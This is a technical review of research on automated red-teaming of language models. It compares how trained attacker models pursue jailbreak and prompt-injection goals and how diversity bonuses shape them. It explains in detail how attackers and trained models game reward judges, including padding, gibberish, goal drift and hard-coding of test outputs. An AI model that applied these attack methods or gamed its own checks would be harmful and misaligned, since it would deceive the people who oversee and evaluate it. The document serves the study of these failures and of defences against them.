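| Curiosity method | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Rules and seed similarity, single attempts | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Sequences, bonus for overall distance | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Sequences, bonus for tactic distance (full method) | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

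All figures are averages over the ten attempts. The paper does not define the ± values, which presumably show the spread across the three runs.

The untrained attacker's 0.24 is a more useful baseline for overall distance than the theoretical maximum, because it is the distance between attacks when a model simply follows varied instructions. Training on the moderation score alone kept 8% of that distance, the curiosity method kept a third, and the full method kept almost 60%.

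Most of the lost diversity was recovered with little loss of success. Adding the rules and seed similarity to the moderation score raised the overall distance from 0.02 to 0.11 and lowered success by 7 percentage points. Training on sequences of attempts raised the distance further, to 0.15, and lowered success by another 3 points. Taking the goal out of the novelty bonus then increased tactic distance from 0.38 to 0.48, while success fell from 86% to 79%. With spreads of 9 and 13 points, that last fall could easily be due to chance.

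Each of the two sequence methods did best on the distance measure it was rewarded for, though the lead on overall distance was only 0.01. Beutel and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works as intended. The result shows that the attacker responds to the bonus, but it is weaker evidence that a person would find the attacks more varied. The study includes no count of distinct tactics and no human ratings to test this.

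Distance also grew from one attempt to the next for the attackers trained on sequences. It did not grow for the single-attempt attackers, even though they got the same request for something different, so the request alone was not enough to increase it.

The methods may differ less in use than the success column suggests. If a developer counts a goal as reached when any of the ten attempts succeeds, the attacker trained on moderation alone and the sequence attackers all reach 100%. The moderation-only attacker does so by repeating itself, and in the published examples it wrote the same question, about a computer crime in a film, for every goal shown, on both the first and the tenth attempt.

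### Why so few attacks reached their assigned goals

The moderation score supplied half of the success reward, and the test used the same score to count successes. Beutel and colleagues also checked the attacks against the rule for each goal, and the picture changed completely:

| Method | Success by moderation score | Success by the goal's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation score only | 96% | 0% |
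| Curiosity method | 69% | 1% |
| Rules and seed similarity, single attempts | 89% | 15% |
| Sequences of attempts, both versions | 86% and 79% | 3% |

About 79% of the full method's attacks drew an answer that the classifier flagged, and about 3% drew the answer the attacker had been instructed to get. Beutel and colleagues conclude that the two signals were hard for the attacker to satisfy together, and that it mostly optimised the moderation score and largely ignored the rule.

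Averaging the two scores allowed this, and the start of training probably made it worse. If almost every early attack gets a rule score near zero, that half of the average is nearly the same for all of them, so small differences in the moderation score determine which attacks become more probable.

The sequence attackers scored much worse on the rule than the single-attempt attacker, even though all of them had the same success reward. One likely reason is that seed similarity, which pulls the attack towards a sample that names the goal, applies only to the first attempt in a sequence. In the other four training attempts, only the rule's half of the success reward kept the attacker on its subject, while the novelty bonus pushed it away from what it had already written.

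The feedback between attempts may have added to the problem. The program labeled an attempt a success whenever the reward was above 0.1. An answer with a moderation score of 0.9 and a rule score of 0 has a success reward of 0.45, so the attacker could miss its goal and still get feedback that it had succeeded. Beutel and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The published examples show the drift. One goal was to justify running someone over, and another was to stir up conflict between other people. By the tenth attempt, the sequence attacker with the ordinary bonus was asking almost the same question for both goals, about an act of sabotage in a book. The full method's tenth attempts were more varied, with one about tax fraud and the other about extortion, but neither was related to its assigned goal.

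This casts some doubt on the tactic distance of 0.48, because the method removes only the directions associated with the assigned goals. When an attacker switches to an unassigned crime, part of the change of subject may stay in the embedding and count as a change of tactic.

In a workshop abstract, Beutel and colleagues wrote that sequence training increased diversity with "only a marginal decrease in effectiveness". The full paper's abstract says instead that the attacks remain effective. Both descriptions fit the moderation figures reasonably well, but success as measured by the rule fell by four fifths.

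### Which part of the reward produced the variety

To separate the effects of the rule and seed similarity, the researchers trained one attacker without the rule and another without seed similarity, then compared them with the attacker that had both. The rule without seed similarity added little variety, and that attacker performed much like the one trained on moderation alone. Seed similarity without the rule made the attacks considerably more varied. Sequence training increased variety further but slightly reduced success.

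Each version had only one run, which could be misleading given how much three runs of the same method differed. But the result agrees with the success figures, because a rule that the attacker doesn't follow can't do much to spread its attacks across goals.

OpenAI's announcement of the study doesn't mention seed similarity, which contributed more to variety than the rules did in the ablation. The announcement's example, an attacker seeking illicit advice such as how to steal a car, also belongs to the task where the attacker mostly ignored the rule.

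Some of the attacker's variety comes from the sample attacks, which reflect the variety that a language model or a dataset had already put into the goals. That variety can't be only in subject, since the single-attempt attacker's tactic distance was 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the moderation-only attacker. But an attacker that stays close to its samples depends on their quality.

### Results on prompt injection

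For injection, the rule was the only success signal, so the attacker had no moderation score to fall back on.

| Method | Success by the goal's rule | Overall distance | Tactic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Rules and seed similarity, single attempts | 32% ± 10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Sequences, bonus for overall distance | 42% ± 4 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
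| Sequences, bonus for tactic distance (full method) | 35% ± 3 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training raised success from 2% to between 32% and 42%, so an attacker can learn from automatically written rules when there is no easier reward to pursue. This is the best evidence that the failure on unsafe content came from how the two signals were combined. The comparison is imperfect, though, because making a reply include a link is probably easier to learn and to grade than extracting detailed criminal advice from a model trained to refuse.

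The evidence for the novelty bonus is much weaker on this task. All three trained methods had nearly the same overall distance, only slightly below the untrained attacker's, and Beutel and colleagues credit the varied goals for keeping it high. Sequence training did not raise the ten-attempt average. The full method's tactic distance was 0.06 higher than the single-attempt attacker's, less than half the latter's spread of 0.15. The evidence that sequences help therefore comes mostly from the trend within a sequence, where later attempts were further apart than earlier ones.

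The printed attacks are also not very varied. The single-attempt attacker made much the same polite request on its tenth attempt as on its first. The full method's tenth attempts usually made a similar request in a more casual tone, with slang or a cheerful remark at the end. Beutel and colleagues present these examples as evidence that removing the goal from the bonus helps. Most of them would presumably count as one strategy for He and colleagues, who define an injection strategy as a way of overriding the user's instruction. A target that learned to resist the plain request might also resist the cheerful one, but the study provides no evidence on this because it did not train the target on any of the attacks.

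The same kind of rule determined both the reward and the reported success rates, and no other judge checked the outcome, so any weakness in the grader that the attackers learned to exploit would raise both. The goals were also mild, whereas GPT-Red, from Wallace and colleagues, pursues goals such as stealing data and deleting directories. Wallace and colleagues later grouped the 2024 study with work that relied on prompted attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few environments.

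### How fair the comparison with the curiosity method was

The curiosity method performed badly on unsafe content, with less variety than any version of the combined reward and an average success rate of 69%. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, the published 69% ± 42 could come from three runs at 93%, 93% and 21%. That would mean the method usually works but occasionally breaks down, which is a different problem from succeeding about two thirds of the time in every run. The paper doesn't report the runs separately, although Tava notes that doing so is useful when reinforcement learning results come from so few runs.

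Part of the shortfall also came from the ten-attempt test. The curiosity attacker had a high success rate on its first attempt but a lower one afterward, because it had not been trained on inputs that included its own earlier attacks. The moderation-only attacker had not been trained on them either, but it could ignore the history and repeat itself without lowering its success rate.

Beutel and colleagues changed several details of Hong and colleagues' original implementation. They compared each new attack only with the last ten batches instead of the whole training history, so an attack from eleven batches ago could earn the full bonus again. They also added their own length penalty, which is easier to defend because they applied it to every method.

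OpenAI took the weights unchanged from the original paper. Hong and colleagues had chosen them for a far smaller attacker, and they warn that the novelty weight needs tuning and may depend on the model or the task. Zhao and colleagues later found that the default weight failed against harder targets, so a tuned version might have done better in OpenAI's experiments.

In OpenAI's examples, the curiosity attacker's outputs are strings of words joined by underscores, nearly identical for unrelated goals. Beutel and colleagues remark that they look uniform to a person despite a seemingly high distance score. These outputs suggest another difference in method, as Hong and colleagues penalised gibberish in their instruction-following tests, but Beutel and colleagues don't mention doing so.

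The two teams also measured different things. Hong and colleagues assessed all the attacks written during training, which is more relevant to developers who only want a collection of attacks. Beutel and colleagues assessed the finished attacker, which is more relevant to developers who want to reuse it. They ran it at a temperature of 0, which removes whatever randomness it had learned from the entropy bonus.

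The curiosity method might still have lost a better-matched contest. Its overall distance was 0.08 and the full method's was 0.14, a gap three times the spread of either result. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, also found that attackers trained with a reward for novelty could still collapse or fail to produce effective attacks, so OpenAI's implementation is probably not the only reason for the weak result. But the full method led the curiosity method by only 3% to 1% in reaching the assigned goals.

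## How attackers exploit the reward, and how to detect it

An attacker can raise its reward without revealing a weakness that matters to the developer. Each signal in the combined reward allows this in its own way:

| Signal | What the attacker can do | Why the result has little value |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation score | Draw out harmless answers that the classifier scores as harmful | The target did nothing wrong |
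| Moderation score, when each attack has an assigned goal | Pursue an easier goal | The assigned goal remains untested |
| Rule-based reward | Draw out text that fits the wording of the rule but not its purpose | The target did not do what the rule was meant to detect |
| Novelty bonus | Add padding, gibberish or small changes of wording | The tactic is the same as before |
| Any success signal | Write attacks that need access no real adversary would have | Nobody could carry them out |

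A more accurate judge would prevent only some of these exploits. A judge can correctly label an answer harmful and still reward the attacker for meeting an easier goal, as happened when OpenAI's attacker largely ignored its assigned rules. It can also correctly label the result of an attack that no outsider could carry out, so GPT-Red's training includes separate validity checks.

Some of the best-known results of curiosity-driven red teaming probably come from answers that the classifier misjudged. Hong and colleagues print four supposedly toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat in their main text, and all four thank the user and then politely deny something. This shared form suggests a consistent classifier error. A novelty bonus would not reveal this error, because the four prompts concern different subjects.

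### How a new signal can open a new exploit

A novelty bonus makes repetition less profitable, but it also gives the attacker a reason to disguise repetition. Beutel and colleagues included a length factor in their reward because arbitrary extra text easily raised the measured diversity. With the rescaling written out, the factor for an attack of length $\ell$ is:

$$R_{\text{len}}=0.5+\frac{0.5}{1+e^{10(u-0.5)}},\qquad u=\frac{\min(\max(\ell-100,\,0),\,100)}{100}$$

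As the length goes from 100 to 200, $u$ rises from 0 to 1 and the factor falls from about 1 to about 0.5.

Attackers can still increase their reward by padding attempts, despite the length penalty. In the earlier example of the diversity term, an attempt gets a factor of 0.08 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.5 at a distance of 0.3. If padding the attempt from a length of 100 to 200 increases its distance from 0.2 to 0.3, the length factor halves, but the reward still roughly triples. Padding beyond 200 doesn't reduce the length factor any further. Beutel and colleagues used the length penalty in all their experiments, so they have no comparison showing how much padding it prevented.

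Gibberish can earn reward from two signals at once. It differs from earlier attacks, so it earns a novelty bonus, and it can also cause a classifier to give a high toxicity score, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Hong and colleagues therefore added a reward for natural-sounding language. This reward conflicts with their entropy bonus, which favours improbable text, so the developer also has to balance the weights of these two terms.

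Multiplying the signals means that failed attacks get no novelty bonus, but an attacker can still combine a real success with false novelty, as in the padding example.

A novelty bonus may also help the attacker find flaws in the success judge. It pushes the attacker towards unusual attacks, which may draw unusual answers. A judge trained mostly on ordinary conversations is probably less reliable on such answers.

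### NVIDIA's attackers with a single detector

In their early trials, Padmakumar and colleagues used a single garak detector to reward each attacker. The three goals were to make the target produce malware, images whose web addresses leak personal data, or ANSI escape sequences (codes that a computer terminal interprets as commands).

Training usually raised the success rate, but some attackers exploited the reward. They made the vague requests for a security script in the malware runs, and they sometimes learned to repeat an example attack from their prompts. The detector for escape sequences was too broad, like the malware detector, because it counted codes that colour text as well as more dangerous ones that switch a terminal's auxiliary port on or off.

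The main attackers earned their rewards from generated questions instead, and they wrote more complex attacks. The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking in these attackers and suggest that the detailed prompts and varied questions discouraged it.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison changed several things at once. The new prompts described a goal and a way to disguise it but gave the attacker no complete attack to copy. The malware goal was also reserved for testing, so these attackers were never rewarded by the detector that the earlier one had exploited. The absence of vague script requests is therefore weak evidence that generated questions are harder to exploit. A fairer test would train two attackers on malware with identical prompts, one rewarded by the detector and the other by the questions, and have specialists check the answers.

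### Predicting which judge errors a model will exploit

The clearest measurements come from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems, using language-model judges as the only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct.

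Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind of empty answer and how often the model produced it. They combined the two into a number they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,p\,f$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per update, $p$ is the share of answers that are of this kind, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Their runs used 256 answers per update. If 4% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts half of them, the model collects about five undeserved rewards per update. If another kind makes up only 0.5% of answers, it yields about one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The model should therefore exploit the more common kind first.

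The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. Looking only at how often the judge accepted each kind of answer identified the right one in six runs, and looking only at how often the model gave each kind at the start identified it in two. A developer who tests only which bad answers a judge accepts could therefore fix the wrong flaw first.

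A judge's overall accuracy was no better at predicting whether it was vulnerable. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was vulnerable in all three runs, while a related judge with 93.3% was vulnerable in only one.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers were of these kinds, so the researchers made the exploits easier to reach by inserting empty answers into an earlier stage of training. These made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and only 3% to 3.8% in six further runs, where exposure again predicted the first exploit every time. The study is therefore good evidence about which reachable flaw a small model will exploit, but not about how often models reach such flaws unaided.

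In red teaming, the judge usually scores the target's answer instead of the attacker's text, so $p$ is the share of attacks that make the target write something the judge scores incorrectly. This share depends on both the attacker and the target, so an attacker might exploit a flaw in the judge easily with one target but almost never reach it with another.

### Why a rare error can dominate training

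*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. It distinguishes random errors, which are equally likely for any answer with the same true result, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword.

With random errors, the average reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^*$$

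Here $r^*$ is 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, $\tilde r$ is the judge's reward, $\rho^{+}$ is the probability that the judge accepts a failure, and $\rho^{-}$ is the probability that it rejects a success. If $\rho^{+}$ is 10% and $\rho^{-}$ is 20%, a failure earns 0.1 on average and a success earns 0.8. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but real successes still earn more on average.

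Models can often learn despite many random errors in their rewards, though some tolerate fewer than others. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed with only 30% reversed.

Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones that start at the same rate. Suppose every attack fails, but the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the answers. In about 28% of groups of 16 attacks, the judge makes at least one error. If it accepts only one answer in a group, the attack that produced it gets an advantage of +3.87. When the errors are random, similar attacks in later groups are no more likely to earn a reward than any others, so the effects tend to cancel out. But if the 2% are all answers of one kind, training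 keeps reinforcing the attacks that produce them, and the error could eventually affect most answers.

Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, tested this with a checker for arithmetic problems that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When exploiting a flaw earned a reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because doing so had too small an advantage over its other answers.

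Exploiting such a flaw stands out more when a red-teaming attacker is new, because it has fewer real successes. If only 4% of its attacks succeed, as in the first updates of Tava's runs, an exploit that works half the time is far better than average. The results of Lyu and colleagues fit this argument. Their models exploited judges only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight tries. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on these problems as on easy ones, because fewer other answers in its group were accepted.

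### An audit of an attacker with 90% reported success

Suppose a trained attacker makes 1,000 attacks, and the training judge counts 900 as successes. People check all 1,000 and confirm 600. For simplicity, assume the judge never misses a real success. The untrained attacker had 20 real successes in 1,000 attacks, and the judge wrongly accepted another 20.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
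| Real successes | 20 | 600 |
| Failures that the judge accepted | 20 | 300 |
| Failures that the judge rejected | 960 | 100 |
| Reported success rate | 4% | 90% |
| Real success rate | 2% | 60% |
| Share of failures that the judge accepted | 2% | 75% |

The attacker has become much better at real attacks, but a third of its rewards are now undeserved. The judge is unchanged, but it now accepts 75% of failed attacks instead of 2% because training has changed the kinds of failure it receives. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both kinds of judge error on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

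The choice of measure also affects how reliable the judge appears. The share of accepted attacks that were failures fell from half before training to a third afterwards, so a developer who tracked only that share might conclude that the judge had become more reliable.

The next step is to sort the 300 misjudged attacks by tactic and by the form of the target's answer. If 270 drew the same kind of harmless reply, the attacker has probably found a systematic flaw, and the developer should repair the judge and train again. If the errors are spread across many tactics and forms of answer, the judge may be too lenient.

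Auditors should also check attacks that the judge rejected, since some may be real successes. Most teams would have to work from a sample. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen attacks are real successes, the true rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. That is precise enough to reveal a 30-point gap but not a 5-point one. A sample of 100 also has a 37% chance of missing an exploit that appears in 1% of attacks.

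Human audits can check both an automatic judge and an attacker. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, had three experts rate 132 answers from 30 conversations and compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.747. This is fairly high, but kappa doesn't show whether the remaining errors mostly inflate the success rate. The 132 answers also provide less information than answers from 132 separate conversations would.

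### Separate judges and groups of judges

Guo and colleagues trained their attacker with rewards from a small safety classifier called HarmAug-Guard. They tested it with GPT-4o because the attacker had not been trained against that judge. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the target's answer the highest harm score, 5 out of 5. The attacker still averaged 81.5% success across 12 targets, so it is unlikely to have mainly learned the small classifier's quirks.

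A second judge is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the training judge's. In the audit example, a second judge that independently accepts 2% of failures would give a success rate of about 61%, close to the true 60%. One that repeats 200 of the training judge's 300 errors would give 80%. The developer might then dismiss the 10-point gap between the two judges as a difference in strictness.

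Related judges often share errors, because they may have learned from similar data or from each other's outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. The standard formula for averaging $n$ equally correlated measurements shows how this can happen:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,c}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, the effective number is about 2. In another study they review, training against judges that reason before answering produced outputs that also fooled the more trusted judge used as a check.

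Evidence from training chatbots and coding models also suggests that averaging judges helps only partly. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gamed the tests in programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Llama 3.1 8B gamed the tests 56.9% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 40.6% of the time when several reward models were averaged.

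Their own method lowered it to 18.4%. They train one model to exploit the reward model, and a classifier called the auditor to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. In the main training, they multiply the reward $R$ by a power of the auditor's estimate $A$ that the response is genuine:

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\,A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=1$, a response with a reward of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.2 receives a final reward of 0.18. The method requires access to the judge's internal activity, which developers don't have when they use a commercial service. In red teaming, the auditor might also misclassify a new kind of real success as an exploit, which would discourage the discoveries the novelty bonus is meant to encourage.

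### Narrower rules and topic checks

Beutel and colleagues report encouraging but anecdotal evidence that narrower rules reduce exploitation of the grader. But a narrow rule can miss successful attacks, as garak's malware detector did with some Python code. Using several questions may help, but if one model answers them all, a misleading phrase could affect every answer.

A separate check can stop the attacker from drifting to an easier goal. Guo and colleagues use a language classifier to discard conversations that leave the assigned topic. Removing this check lowered success on their three test targets by 10, 3.5 and 7 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o. However, the check discards a message only when the classifier assigns more than a 10% probability that the message contradicts the goal, so an unrelated message may count as neutral and pass.

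### Harmless controls

Controls test the judge on cases where success should be impossible. For prompt injection, a developer can repeat each user request without the hidden instruction. If the attacker's goal is to add a link to a certain site and 15% of these control answers contain that link, the judge would credit some attacks that had no effect.

To test a classifier for unsafe content, the developer can keep an attack's framing but replace its subject with something harmless. If the classifier still flags a violent story when the information requested is a bread recipe, it is probably responding to the story. People don't have to label each answer in these tests, because any answer the classifier flags is suspect if the subjects are truly harmless. But the tests can miss errors that occur only with harmful subjects, such as flagging a partial refusal that discusses the topic without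 giving useful help.

### Repairing the judge

Developers can repair a judge by training it on examples of a known exploit, but the judge may still be vulnerable to others. According to Gupta and Joshi, Li and colleagues tried this repair on a judge that accepted certain meaningless answers. Over ten runs, the average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses that such errors had caused no longer occurred. A new search then found other meaningless answers that the repaired judges accepted up to 31% of the time.

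Lyu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they used a fixed rule to block individual exploits. In the two runs where they blocked the exploit that the model had originally found first, the model found a different one, only 10 updates later in one run and 20 in the other than it had found the original. Each repair therefore needs to be followed by another round of training and another audit.

A trusted judge could also supply some of the rewards during training. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker every ten updates lessened the damage from milder flaws, but the checker had to be used every second update to prevent collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the answers that triggered the flaw. For unsafe content, the closest equivalent to a correct checker is a human expert. In a run like Tava's, that expert would have to judge 1,536 answers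 in every second batch.

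## Getting varied attacks without a novelty bonus

A novelty bonus needs a measure of how different two attacks are, and attackers can exploit flaws in that measure. Some researchers leave out the bonus and change another part of the system instead.

The simplest way to get more varied attacks is to assign more varied goals, but this mainly varies what the attacks ask for. Beutel and colleagues gave their attacker thousands of generated goals, and it still tended to reuse one pattern. Other methods change how the developer stores attacks, how often the attacker should use each attack, or which target it attacks.

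### Keeping the best attack of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) stores attacks in a grid called an archive. For example, a grid of ten harm categories by ten attack styles would have 100 cells. The method builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for many different solutions by keeping the best one found so far in each cell.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a program that picks a stored attack at random, along with the cell that the next attack should fill. A language model rewrites the stored attack to fit that cell, since an attack that works for one kind of harm often works for another with small changes. The target answers the new attack, a judge compares the result with that of the attack already in the cell, and the program keeps the more effective attack.

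Repeating an attack gains nothing here, because fifty versions of it all compete for the same cell. The developer can also see which cells are still empty.

However, the attacks vary only in the ways the grid's labels describe. If two quite different tactics fall under the same labels, the archive keeps only one of them. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lists the archive's fixed size as a remaining problem. Zhao and colleagues object that people have to design the labels, write the instructions for the rewriting and judging models, and supply the starting attacks.

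Later versions define the cells differently or remove them. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of attack text. This leaves fewer possibilities to explore but makes the results easier for defenders to sort. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups attacks into "species" by comparing their text. Nobody has to list the styles in advance, but text comparisons, like embeddings, may separate attacks more by subject than by tactic.

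*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) applies the idea to trained attackers, which learn to write attacks for a given category of harm and style, so a developer can request each combination. This works only if the attacker follows the request, and OpenAI's attacker largely ignored its assigned goals when it could earn reward without pursuing them.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

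Suppose three attacks have rewards of 4, 4 and 2. An attacker trained to maximise its average reward can reach 4 by repeating the first attack. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to use each attack with probability proportional to its reward. The rewards add up to 10, so the probabilities should be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The average reward falls to 3.6, but the attacker keeps using all three attacks.

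Lee and colleagues trained attackers this way. Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text, so the program learns an estimate of the total, $Z$, while it trains the attacker. For each attack $x$, it tries to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\left(\log\frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the attack's current probability and $R(x)$ is its reward. In the example, the loss is zero for all three attacks when $Z$ is 10 and the probabilities are correct. If the attacker used the first attack 80% of the time, the fraction would be 8/4 and the loss about 0.48. Training would then make that attack less common even though it works, which a reward for success alone gives no reason to do.

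The reward combines harm with natural language:

$$R(x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log c(x,y)\big]\right)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is a classifier's probability that the target's answer $y$ is harmful, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the attack's probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. For example, suppose one attack always scores 0.9 and another always scores 0.6. With $\beta=1$, the first part of the reward is 1.5 times as large for the first attack. With $\beta=0.1$, it is about 58 times as large, so the attacker should almost always choose the first attack.

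*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ideal attacker under an ordinary KL penalty has nearly the same form as the flow network's. The flow network's advantage may therefore come more from how it learns than from the ideal it is trained towards. It can train on stored attacks and on attacks sampled at different temperatures, whereas the ordinary method in the paper's comparison learns only from the attacker's latest output.

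Flow networks alone did poorly against targets with safety training, where attacks rarely succeed, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They saved the attacks that scored well on both harm and naturalness, then went back to the original attacker and trained it to imitate them all equally. In one experiment, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two.

They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small safety-trained model, and then tried the attacks on ten other models. The table gives the share that drew a harmful answer from the original target and from two of the others:

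| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity method | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flow network | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| Flow network, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% |

The first attacker wrote almost the same attack every time, and it worked on only one of the ten other models. The zeros for the curiosity method probably understate how well it can work. Hong and colleagues' own attacker got flagged replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, though with a different classifier, and the method's default weights are known to work poorly on difficult targets.

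### Why proportional sampling can still miss attacks

Zhao and colleagues object that this training gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem because the attacker has to find an attack before it can learn how often to use it.

This could happen in the earlier example if the attacker had only ever tried the first and third attacks, with rewards of 4 and 2. It could use them two-thirds and one-third of the time and learn a total of 6. The loss would then be zero for both, so the attacker could not tell from it that another attack with a reward of 4 exists.

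Yun and colleagues found that flow-network attackers tended to settle on attacks that were easy to find. The examples they print from one such attacker all seek the same kind of private information. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) add that flow networks are unstable to train and that noisy rewards speed up their collapse. Their version compares attacks in pairs, so it doesn't need to estimate $Z$. In the example, the first attack should be twice as common as the third whatever the total is. The method also filters out noisy rewards and discourages gibberish.

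### Training the target to resist

Yun and colleagues keep the flow network but periodically train the target to refuse the successful attacks collected so far. They then reset the attacker to its starting weights and clear its stored attacks. Old attacks earn little reward against the retrained target, so the new attacker has to find others. A separate collection keeps the successes from every round.

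The researchers used each method's attacks to train four small models, then measured how often those models resisted attacks from all the methods. Models trained on the curiosity method's attacks resisted 82.9% of the time on average, compared with 91.0% for the ordinary flow network and 99.7% for the version with a changing target. The changing-target version's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against models trained on the ordinary flow network's attacks, while the ordinary network's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against models trained on the changing-target version's. The extra steps added only about 6% to training time.

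This is strong evidence that the collected attacks covered more weaknesses, at least as judged by the classifier that also supplied the reward. It is weaker evidence about the attacker itself, because each reset replaces a narrowed attacker with a fresh one, so the collection can become varied even if every attacker narrows. These comparisons also add the reset and the changing target together, so they can't separate the two effects.

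Self-RedTeam, the system in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, never resets its attacker. One language model plays both attacker and target and learns from both roles. The attacker rewrites a given request, which may be harmful or harmless. It earns reward when a harmful request gets a harmful answer or when the target refuses a harmless one. Other terms reward using the correct output format and keeping the original request's intent, but no term rewards novelty.

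An attacker trained against a fixed target used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse as measured by embeddings.

However, a changing target was not enough by itself to produce varied attacks. Both roles normally reason privately before they write, and without this step, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all, behind even the attacker with a fixed target. Sharing one set of weights may also matter, since training the model to defend changes the attacker too. As the target improved, the self-play attacker succeeded less often, so some of its variety may come from failed attacks.

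### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red combines varied scenarios with a changing group of targets, on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it against earlier OpenAI models and GPT-5.5 itself.

They built most of the scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing the web, reading email, calling software tools and editing code. Each round of training then follows these steps:

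1. A program chooses a scenario, a target, a goal for the attacker and the place where the attack will go.
2. GPT-Red sees limited information about the task, usually the user's latest message and the original text in that place. It tests drafts on the target and submits one attack.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. If it isn't, GPT-Red earns 0.
4. The program inserts a valid attack, and the target continues its work.
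5. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns reward for resisting and completing the user's task.
6. The program updates both models.

The checks restrict GPT-Red more than an outsider's access would. It can usually change only one tool's response or a small set of unimportant files. Some scenarios also limit the attack's length or require the attack to match the tool's usual format. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts that the target needs to answer the user. In jailbreaking tasks, the attack must resemble a plausible conversation.

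Wallace and colleagues judged the checks highly effective after inspecting their results, but they give no error rates. Attackers still commonly exploited ambiguous rules in the scenarios, under which a program could mark a reasonable answer from the target as a failure. One of the paper's test sets consists of such attacks, so some measured successes may be due to a fault in the scenario rather than in the target.

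### The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied

One of OpenAI's stated aims was a strong attacker that produces different types of attack even for the same goal. Yet the reward Wallace and colleagues describe has no diversity term, and they do not test what a novelty bonus would have added. They base their claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse on reading the attacks, and report no embedding distances or counts of tactics.

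They report that early attackers trained with a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more targets helped, especially when the targets were robust to different attacks. They publish no measurements of this improvement.

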